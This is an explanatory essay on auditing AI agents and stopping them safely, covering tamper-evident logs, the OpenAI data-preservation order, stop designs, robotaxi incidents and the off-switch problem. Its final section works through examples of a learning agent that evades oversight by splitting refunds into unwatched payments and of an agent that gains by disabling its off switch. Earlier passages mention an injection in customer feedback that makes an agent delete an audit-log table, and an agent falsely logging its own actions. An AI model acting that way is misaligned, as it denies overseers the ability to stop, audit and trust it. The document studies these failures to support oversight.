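The auditor recalculates the codes from the top. Entry 1 matches. Entry 2 gives e410 where the log has a93f, which exposes the change. Entry 3 also fails, although its text is unchanged, because its code depends on entry 2's code.

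A careful administrator would also replace the stored codes with e410 and 6b77. The chain would then be consistent, and an auditor who had only the log could not detect the change. Signatures make such a change detectable. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and signs each record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The administrator can recalculate the codes but cannot sign the altered records without the private key.

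The log's reliability then depends on who holds that key. If the energy company holds it, the company can rewrite and re-sign its whole log, and an auditor would catch this only with an independent copy of an earlier code. Depositing the latest code with an outsider every night would provide that copy. It would also reveal whether anyone had deleted the last few entries, which the chain alone cannot show because it remains valid when shortened.

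An intact chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the system wrote them. If the agent itself wrote "account number deleted" when it had moved the number into the PDF, the chain preserves the false entry. It is therefore safer if the mail system or the checking software writes the entries instead of the agent. Signing also has to start early because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing an old log protects it only from that moment on, and someone may have edited it before.

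### How far current agents fall short, and what fixing it takes

None of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed meets all five conditions, and only two offer any protection against undetected changes to their records. The group's own evidence has three parts, all from tools its members built.

To assess the state of public agent projects, Nian and colleagues rely on a scanner described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026), which examines an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. In six open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, the scanner reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. These are security flaws, not gaps in a log, but Nian and colleagues argue that a system with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records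 of its actions. The argument is plausible, but the link it draws between the findings and record-keeping is indirect.

The count of 617 may also overstate the number of flaws. On a benchmark of 22 samples, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms. But when the group ran a later version on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. In the six projects, the scanner placed 134 findings in its highest confidence tier, which is perhaps a safer number to quote.

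Checking and recording actions as they happen seems to add little delay. AEGIS intercepts each tool call, scans its contents, applies the deployer's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 23.1 at the 99th percentile, while a language model commonly takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. A run with 20 tool calls would take about a sixth of a second longer. Yuan and colleagues measured this on a local deployment, so running the checker on a distant server would add network delay. The figures also exclude the time a person spends on a held call. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes similar checks inside an operating system's kernel, reports that chaining takes only 0.73 microseconds per record.

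AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a suite compiled by Yuan and colleagues, and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" in their conditions, a pattern that attackers also use. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular deployer, whose false-alarm rate may depend on how often its agent writes such queries. Each false alarm can also leave a block and a retry in the log, mixing innocent retries with suspicious ones. AEGIS covers only calls that pass through it, and it records the component that made a call but not the full chain of responsibility behind it.

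The third part concerns text that has been separated from its log, such as when someone copies an agent's answer into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for putting a faint signature into the text itself. A language model writes by choosing each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of probabilities. The method shifts those probabilities slightly, in a pattern set by a secret key that differs for each agent. An auditor who holds the keys scores stretches of the finished text against each one and looks for the points where the best match changes.

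In teams of four to six agents, a method that puts a signature in each agent's text assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. It helped less with finding the agent responsible for a failure. With all names stripped from the transcripts, it identified that agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.2% without it. Even with the names intact, the figure was 33% to 54%, so a good record does not make it easy to identify the responsible agent. The method works only if operators installed it in every agent beforehand, and heavy rewording removes the signature. It can't show an auditor whether anyone approved the text.

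Nian and colleagues have not yet taken any deployed system from logging to a verdict. They also studied only open-source projects, and commercial developers may keep better internal records than outsiders can see.

### Who audits, and with what access

The people who might examine the refund email need different kinds of access. The employee mainly needs a readable list of what the agent did. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build an interface for this as well as a full log of inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. An internal auditor can read the full log but works for the organisation being audited, which also controls the log and perhaps the signing key. A regulator or hired outside auditor can verify signatures independently but depends on the organisation for the log.

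EU law will require high-risk systems to support logging, but a log does not help an outsider who cannot access it. Nian and colleagues cite 2024 work by Birhane and colleagues that documented structural barriers that can deny auditors the access and resources they need. They propose a modest remedy, an "Auditability Card" on which every developer of an agent would publicly answer six questions: which actions the system records, which phases it records, which rules an auditor can check, how far responsibility is traceable, what protects the record, and what happens when logs go missing. According to their sample card for AEGIS, the system has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. Such a card could at least show a regulator or a customer, before anything goes wrong, what an audit would be unable to establish.

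Access gets harder when a run crosses company boundaries. If the supplier hosts its PDF tool on its own servers, it holds part of the record and the energy company holds the rest. Bengio and colleagues make whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such trails coherent. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several parties could reach a joint verdict without any one of them holding the complete record.

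### The cost of keeping records

Storage is a minor cost for a company of this size. If the record of one email, including both drafts, the attachment and the tool calls, takes up 2 megabytes, 300 emails a day come to about 220 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

Personal data is a bigger problem. The log of the refund email contains the account number that the rule was supposed to keep out of the email, and the company holds that copy for as long as it keeps the log. Data protection law is a reason to record less. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how to design records and suggest redaction, selective recording and restricted access, but they acknowledge that they have not established which of these measures leave a record good enough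 for an audit.

Hashing partly solves this problem. The company could keep the account number in a separate file and put only its hash in the log, calculated together with a secret random value. The random value stops an attacker from finding the number by trying possible account numbers until one matches. An auditor with access to the file and the random value can confirm that the file matches the log. If the customer asks for deletion, the company deletes both, and the chain stays intact. But the auditor can then no longer check anything that depends on the number, such as whether the PDF contained it, just as if the number had never been recorded.

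A detailed log is also a target for attackers, who may want to read it or destroy it. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists credentials, files and payment information among what people entrust to ChatGPT, which then had 800 million weekly users. Yuan and colleagues open with the example of an agent that reads customer feedback containing hidden instructions and issues a database command that would delete a table called "audit_log".

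### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit shows how these drawbacks arise in a deployed system. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and wanted ChatGPT's past outputs as evidence. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until further notice, even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. The next day OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

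According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It also covered businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed to store none of their data. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. Many large organisations therefore kept their privacy terms, while private users lost the ability to delete their data.

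On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order requiring OpenAI to preserve user data. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Auditors of any system could make a similar argument, because the entries people most want to delete may be the ones an audit needs.

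OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended as of 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also go on preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains that the plaintiffs named. It said in October that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the held data, and that it would not hand the data to the Times, the court or anyone else at that time. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist, without any outsider having examined it.

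The plaintiffs got access to conversations through separate orders. They first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and in November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she refused to reconsider because OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the logs were de-identified and covered by a protective order. OpenAI says it complied, under controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that isn't directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from the period before it had a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's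 Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also claimed that OpenAI had made the data it handed over unfit for analysis, according to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). Removing private details can damage evidence unintentionally. News articles are full of names, dates and places, so a tool that strips out personal details could easily remove the passages that the plaintiffs need to compare with their own articles.

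OpenAI rejects the accusations. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that in August the company urged the judge to refuse sanctions that could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats, so it too wants the de-identified sample to count as evidence.

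## What does it take to stop a running AI system safely?

To stop a running AI system safely, an operator needs a control that works whatever the system is doing, and a plan for the work it leaves half done. If the energy company's billing agent is switched off after taking €84 out of one account but before putting it into another, the customer is left €84 short. A driverless taxi that halts in the middle lane of a fast road endangers its passengers. Engineers therefore aim for a safe state, in which the stopped system causes no further harm, though finding one can be harder than halting the system.

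### Where to put the stop control

A language model only writes text. When the billing agent sends an email, the model writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the company's mail account carries it out. The legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that operators can intervene at this step. Whatever the model writes, the company can stop the agent by withdrawing the program's password or cutting its connection to the mail system.

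A stop of this kind runs outside the agent's reasoning. The alternative is an instruction to the model, such as "stop when an employee tells you to". The model then has to judge whether the instruction applies, and it may weigh the instruction against its task. It may also obey the wrong person. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to the owner's. An outside control can use an ordinary login to check who is pressing the button.

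Outside controls are also vulnerable, because they are software that attackers can target. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

A single control also rarely stops everything. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the program's connections to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. If the energy company cuts the connection to the mail system, the program may try another channel. If the model's provider stops answering requests, tool calls the program has already issued still go ahead. If the company shuts down the program's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere. Different firms usually control these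 places, so the employee's stop button may reach only one or two of them.

### From slowing down to switching off

Bengio and colleagues advise developers to offer a range of stops, from slowing and pausing to isolation and finally termination, and to let people redirect an agent without abandoning its whole task. Their example is IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which first limits how often an agent can call its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources and, in critical cases, uses a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover.

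Slowing the billing agent could mean limiting it to 30 emails a day instead of 300. A pause would hold all new work. The employee could redirect the agent by telling it to answer without attachments. An isolated agent could still read complaints and write drafts, but it could not reach the mail server or the payment system. Termination would end the run and revoke the agent's passwords. Bengio and colleagues let deployers decide how serious a problem must be for each step.

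The milder steps are useful partly because people hesitate to use harsh ones. According to Herrmann's *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), people tend to avoid an emergency stop when it means a costly restart, and they let the process run or find a way around it. Herrmann proposes a third option, interventions, which change an automated system's behaviour until a set time or event, after which it returns to normal. For example, some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cut in and trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it was active again.

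Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take. The examples for the billing agent are invented:

| Level | What the person does | Herrmann's example | Billing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the system for a while, or rejects a decision | Halting automatic parking until a group of children has passed | Holding refunds until the bank's systems are working again |
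| 2 | Takes over in detail, or corrects one decision | Driving by hand past a construction site | Rewriting one email |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Reducing speed through a scenic landscape | Forbidding attachments for one customer |
| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm was needed | Forbidding attachments for a day to see whether complaints rise |
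| 5 | Changes rules for a future period or type of case | Reducing garden watering for several days | Sending next week's refunds above €200 to a person |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes and allows for side effects | Delaying several household appliances until the sun is back | Pausing refunds and payment reminders together |

Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions rather than from experiments, so it is unknown whether users find level 5 harder than level 3. The order also differs from IBM's, which runs from mild to severe. Holding all refunds interferes more with the agent than forbidding attachments for one customer, but takes less thought. An employee in a hurry will probably choose the pause, so a pause should be safe to use at any moment.

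Automatic resumption suits a temporary problem, such as a bank outage. If the employee paused the agent because it was leaking account numbers, a timer that restarted it after an hour would restart the leak, so a person should decide when it resumes. Herrmann adds that when people keep repeating an intervention, that is a reason to change the system permanently. If employees forbid attachments every day, the company should probably remove that ability from the agent.

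### A transfer stopped halfway

Suppose a customer has moved house and has two accounts with the energy company. The old account holds a credit of €84 and the new one holds nothing. The agent has to take €84 out of the old account, add €84 to the new account and email the customer. An employee presses stop just after the first step. The result depends on how the company designed the stop:

| Design | What happens after the employee presses stop | Old account | New account | Total |
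|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain stop | Nothing more runs | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Stop at the next checkpoint | The program adds €84 to the new account, then halts | €0 | €84 | €84 |
| Stop with a compensating action | A recovery program returns €84 to the old account | €84 | €0 | €84 |

The plain stop is the fastest, but it leaves the customer's money in neither account. Restarting the task from the beginning doesn't help, because the program would take out another €84 before adding €84 to the new account. The balances would be −€84 and €84, which still total zero. To prevent this, the company can give each step a unique reference number and have the accounting system ignore any step it has already carried out.

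In the checkpoint design, the developer marks the points at which the books balance, and the program checks for a stop request only at those points. The employee waits at most as long as the longest gap between checkpoints, which may be one second here. But if the second step depends on an outside bank that doesn't respond, the program may never reach the next checkpoint, so the company needs a time limit, after which it uses one of the other stops. The program also finishes any transfer already under way, so if the employee pressed stop because the new account belongs to someone else, that person still gets the money.

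With compensating actions, the program keeps a list of how to reverse each step. Before taking out the €84, it writes "return €84 to the old account". After a stop, a recovery program works through the list from the last entry to the first. The program writes each entry before taking the step because a crash between taking out the money and writing the entry would leave €84 missing with no record of it in the list. Writing the entry first can leave an instruction to reverse a step that never happened, so the recovery program has to check the account before paying anything back.

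If both accounts are in one database, the company can use rollback instead, which restores the state before the task. The database keeps the two changes provisional until both are complete and discards them if a stop comes first, so no other program sees the missing €84. Two organisations rarely share a database, so a transfer between them usually needs compensating actions. These can leave side effects, because the old account showed no credit for a few seconds or minutes, and another program may have sent the customer a payment reminder in that time.

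Compensating actions also limit how the company can stop the agent. If the company withdraws all the agent's passwords and the recovery program relies on the same ones, the program can't return the money. The company also has good reason not to let an agent it has just stopped for misbehaving reverse its own actions. A separate recovery program, with its own passwords that allow it only to reverse listed steps, avoids both problems, but someone has to write and test a reversal for every tool the agent can use.

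Bengio and colleagues found growing interest in designs that let people undo an agent's actions. Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which group actions into bundles that people can reverse as a unit, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI want undo functions to be mandatory. Bengio and colleagues assign responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls its environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

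The best of the three designs depends on the reason for the stop. A checkpoint is suitable when the employee wants to update the agent, and a compensating action when the transfer looks wrong. A plain stop is right when each further second does damage, for instance if the agent is sending customer records to a stranger, and someone can correct the accounts later. An international standard for machines similarly distinguishes stops that cut the power immediately from stops that first bring the machine to rest under control. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause an explosion or a toxic release, so operators must shut it down in a set order. Perez notes that US workplace law provides for an orderly shutdown even when a court has halted an operation because of imminent danger.

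### Effects that no stop reverses

A company can't recall an email once it has arrived. It can send a correction, but if the email contained an account number and went to the wrong person, that person still has the number.

Perez lists messages, orders, payments, calendar entries and changed records among the effects that remain after a halt at any of the six places. Some are easier to repair than others. The company can restore a changed record if it kept the old version. Getting a payment back usually depends on the recipient or a bank, and someone who reverses a share sale has to buy the shares back at the new price. A disclosure is the hardest to repair because no later action can take the information back from the people who have it.

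Developers can reduce the problem by putting the irreversible step last. In the transfer, the email should go out only after the money has arrived, so the company can reverse everything if the system is stopped during the first two steps. Developers can also delay the irreversible step. If the company holds each email in an outbox for ten minutes, the employee can cancel it during that time. With 300 emails spread over an eight-hour day, about six would be waiting at any moment, and customers would hardly notice the delay. An approval prompt before sending is more common, but it takes up the employee's time as well as the customer's.

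### When a taxi stops in the wrong place

A driverless taxi can't go back to an earlier state, and its surroundings determine whether it is safe to stand still. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which it is usually safer to leave the traffic lane than to stay put. The taxi then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software.

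Stopped Waymo taxis obstructed traffic in San Francisco during the power cut of 20 December 2025. A substation fire left 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

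Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed. According to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog. If, hypothetically, staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach a person. Waiting for human advice is therefore a poor safe state when hundreds of cars need help at once, though it works well for a single confused car.

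GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of *Fast Company*'s research in city records, reports almost 1,600 stops lasting two minutes or more. People had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a fire crew on its way to the burning substation by several minutes. These figures are second-hand, but the pattern fits Waymo's own account of a backlog.

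Waymo eventually replaced the scattered stops with an orderly one. The company said it directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Some taxis had blocked others, so the order of withdrawal mattered. Stanford CIS suggests that clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Waymo also updated its software so that cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of blocked streets, but also the number of doubtful crossings that a person checks.

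Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 taxis operated by Baidu also stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, because of what police called a system malfunction. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One taxi's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Police recorded no injuries, although local media reports cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* describe passengers stuck for nearly two hours.

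A Chinese commentary published a hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause. It reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimum risk" response of stopping where they were, and that several rear-end collisions followed. Many industrial plants use a similar principle, in which a lost signal automatically drives the process towards its safe state. This works in a plant because engineers have identified that state beforehand, but the safe state for a moving car changes from one street to the next. According to the same commentary, a draft Chinese national standard completed in June requires a car to handle a lost connection with its own systems instead of relying on remote help.

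A stopping place that is acceptable at first can become a bad one over time. After San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars stood in traffic for so long that some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of the cars, and tow trucks removed others. When a storm approached in November, Waymo acted earlier, reducing its fleet in advance and then pausing the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Two cars still got stuck in the floods, but the smaller fleet meant that fewer cars were at risk of being stranded.

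### Who may stop a system, and on what evidence

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the power cut and spent almost three hours on the phone with the company, according to GSMinfo. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, could not reach the company at first. When he got a message to its co-chief executive, he demanded that Waymo suspend the service, and it did. Waymo could stop its fleet, but the dispatchers and the mayor had no quick way to make it do so.

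Perez argues that a stop depends on institutions as much as on equipment, and that its designers must answer four questions. What can people stop, and how? Who has the authority to do it? What evidence justifies it? Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence? The answers are simple for an escalator. A button stops it at once, anyone may press the button, the danger is visible, and recognising the danger takes no expertise.

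Even this arrangement can fail. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but the button was there both times, so its presence alone did not ensure that someone would press it.

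The answers for the billing agent take more thought. The company could let any employee pause the agent but require a manager to restart it, and it could set the agent to pause automatically after ten blocked drafts in an hour. The fourth question is easy to overlook. A customer who receives someone else's account number may be the first to notice a problem, but she can help only if the company has decided that such a complaint is enough to pause the agent.

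### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 to develop the coding rules and coded the other 1,400. The AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of these. Nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%.

Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical mechanism inside the system. Companies' own decisions accounted for 76, administrative or executive orders for 58, courts for 41, and platforms or other infrastructure providers for 34. One of the company decisions was Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, after Tay began producing racist messages.

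For the incidents without a stop, Perez asked whether one had been possible. In 340 cases a stop was available and nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible in principle, but something was missing. Perez classed the gap as technical if someone would have had to build a new mechanism, and as legal or institutional if the means existed but nobody had the authority to use it or compel its use. The kind of harm made a large difference:

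| Type of harm | Legal or institutional gap | Technical gap | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The pattern by autonomy is similar. The missing element was legal in 87% of cases involving systems that do not act on their own, and in 14% of cases involving agents, a category in which Perez includes driverless cars. The table is weaker evidence than it seems that chatbots and scoring systems need better law while moving machines need better stopping mechanisms, because 18 of the 51 technical gaps under physical harm concern chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

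The coding has weaknesses, especially on whether a stop had been feasible. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read every incident and applied rules that Perez had fixed beforehand. They agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents. Chance agreement was likely because most incidents had the same answer, "no stop", and a measure that corrects for this gives only 0.46 out of 1. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of cases, or 0.32 after the correction. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance and personally decided the cases involving agents or physical harm.

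The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez checked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five. The division into legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because Perez has no figure for how often the models agreed on it. It also depends on a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, on the view that the main thing missing was a legal duty. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of reliable filters would count many of them as technical gaps.

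The 80% figure depends on the definition of a stop. Perez does not count a withdrawal after a completed harm, so the case of a shopping mall that docked its security robots a few days after one hit a child is recorded as having no stop. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018 counts as a stop, and the difference between the two cases is hard to see. The database also relies on reported incidents, so it is less likely to include a system that someone stops quietly before it does damage. The figure describes the recorded failures reasonably well, but it does not estimate how often people manage to stop AI systems in general.

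### What the law says about stopping

Perez then looked for stopping rules in 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding ones in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one entry would make the result seven of 28. Perez also left out laws on activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so the survey does not show which stopping rules apply to driverless taxis.

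Only three of the seven laws provide a way to stop a running system. Vietnam's is the most complete, because it requires developers and providers to suspend or recall a system when a serious incident requires it, and lets the authorities order the same. One of the Korean laws allows the head of any central government agency to demand an emergency shutdown when lives are in imminent danger. The other four laws regulate something other than the running system. California's, for instance, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

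The third is the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires a stop that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but the Act does not define that state or explain how to reach it. It also gives no public authority the power to trigger the stop. None of the 40 documents fully explains how several firms should coordinate a stop, or when a system may start again. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

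When an order to stop is more precise than the available mechanism, the operator may have to stop more than the order covers. In June 2026, the US government cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter against the safeguard bypass that had prompted the order.

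## Does an AI system built to finish its task have a reason to avoid being stopped?

An agent rewarded only for finished tasks has a reason to avoid being stopped, because a stopped task earns nothing. This makes its stop control less safe to rely on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent built only to fetch coffee would do better with its off switch disabled, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

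### How a learner comes to avoid its overseer

Suppose the billing agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error from a numerical reward. It earns 1.0 when it pays a refund through the ordinary payment form. An employee watches that form and stops half the payments at random for spot checks, and a stopped payment earns 0. The agent can also split a refund into several small payments that nobody watches. The extra steps reduce the reward to 0.8, but these payments always go through. The average rewards are:

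payment form: 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

split payments: 0.8

An agent that includes stopped payments in its averages learns to split refunds. It would do so whenever the employee stopped more than a fifth of the payments, because using the form would then earn less than 0.8 on average. The agent would learn this without anyone teaching it to evade oversight, and the employee would notice only that fewer refunds were reaching her screen.

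*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a milder example. A robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box into a warehouse and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. Going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. People's interventions have taught it to neglect the more important job, even though it isn't evading anyone.

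### Safely interruptible agents

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy has two parts. The first changes how the agent's history records a stop. In the refund example, the agent chose "pay" and earned nothing, so it lowered its estimate of what paying was worth. Under their scheme, a stop overrides the agent's choice, and the system carries out "halt" instead of "pay". The history then shows a halt that earned 0, and every payment in it earned 1.0.

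The second part concerns the learning rule. Many learners store a value for each action in each situation and, after every step, move it towards a target. Two standard rules use different targets:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (highest value among the possible next actions)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action taken)

The example sets γ, the factor that makes later rewards count for less, to 1, so it has no effect. On the short route, the agent opens the form, which earns nothing, and then either pays (1.0) or halts (0). Q-learning gives opening the form a value of 1.0 however often the employee forces a halt, because it uses the best next action, which is to pay. Sarsa uses the action actually taken next, which was a halt half the time, and arrives at 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe-Sarsa, uses the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen without the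 override.

| Learner | What the history shows after a stop | Value of the form | Value of splitting | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Sarsa, no override | A payment that earned 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Split refunds |
| Sarsa with override | A halt | 0.5 | 0.8 | Split refunds |
| Q-learning with override | A halt | 1.0 | 0.8 | Use the form |
| Safe-Sarsa with override | A halt | 1.0 | 0.8 | Use the form |

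Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as the best possible agent would if it assumed it would never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa have this property in environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action, which conflicts with having a button that always works. If the employee stopped every payment, the agent would never discover that paying earns 1.0. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent sometimes ignore the button, less and less often as time passes. They prove that one sufficient schedule is to ignore it with probability c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would ignore 14% of presses after a thousand steps and 7% after a million. With a smaller c, the agent obeys the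 button more often but has less room to explore. The conflict affects only agents that keep learning while people use them, so a developer who finishes the training first can add a button that always works.

The method also prevents the agent from learning from stops. If the employee stops a refund because it is going to the wrong customer, the agent may propose the same refund tomorrow. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn about the task from being stopped.

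### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that a robot works for a person's benefit but is unsure what the person wants, and that it treats being stopped as evidence of what the person wants. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Say the billing agent is considering a refund that is worth +10 to the company with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

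0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the agent waits and the employee judges perfectly, she allows every good refund and blocks every bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The gain of 4 is the loss the overseer prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfectly rational overseer never does better by disabling the switch, and does worse if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

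Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the employee misses 86% of bad refunds, about as many as human reviewers missed in one experiment on approval prompts. The table compares several overseers with acting at once, which is worth 2:

| Overseer | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Judges perfectly | 6 | 4 |
| Misses 86% of bad refunds, blocks no good ones | 2.56 | 0.56 |
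| Misses 86% of bad refunds, blocks 10% of good ones | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Blocks half of all refunds at random | 1 | −1 |

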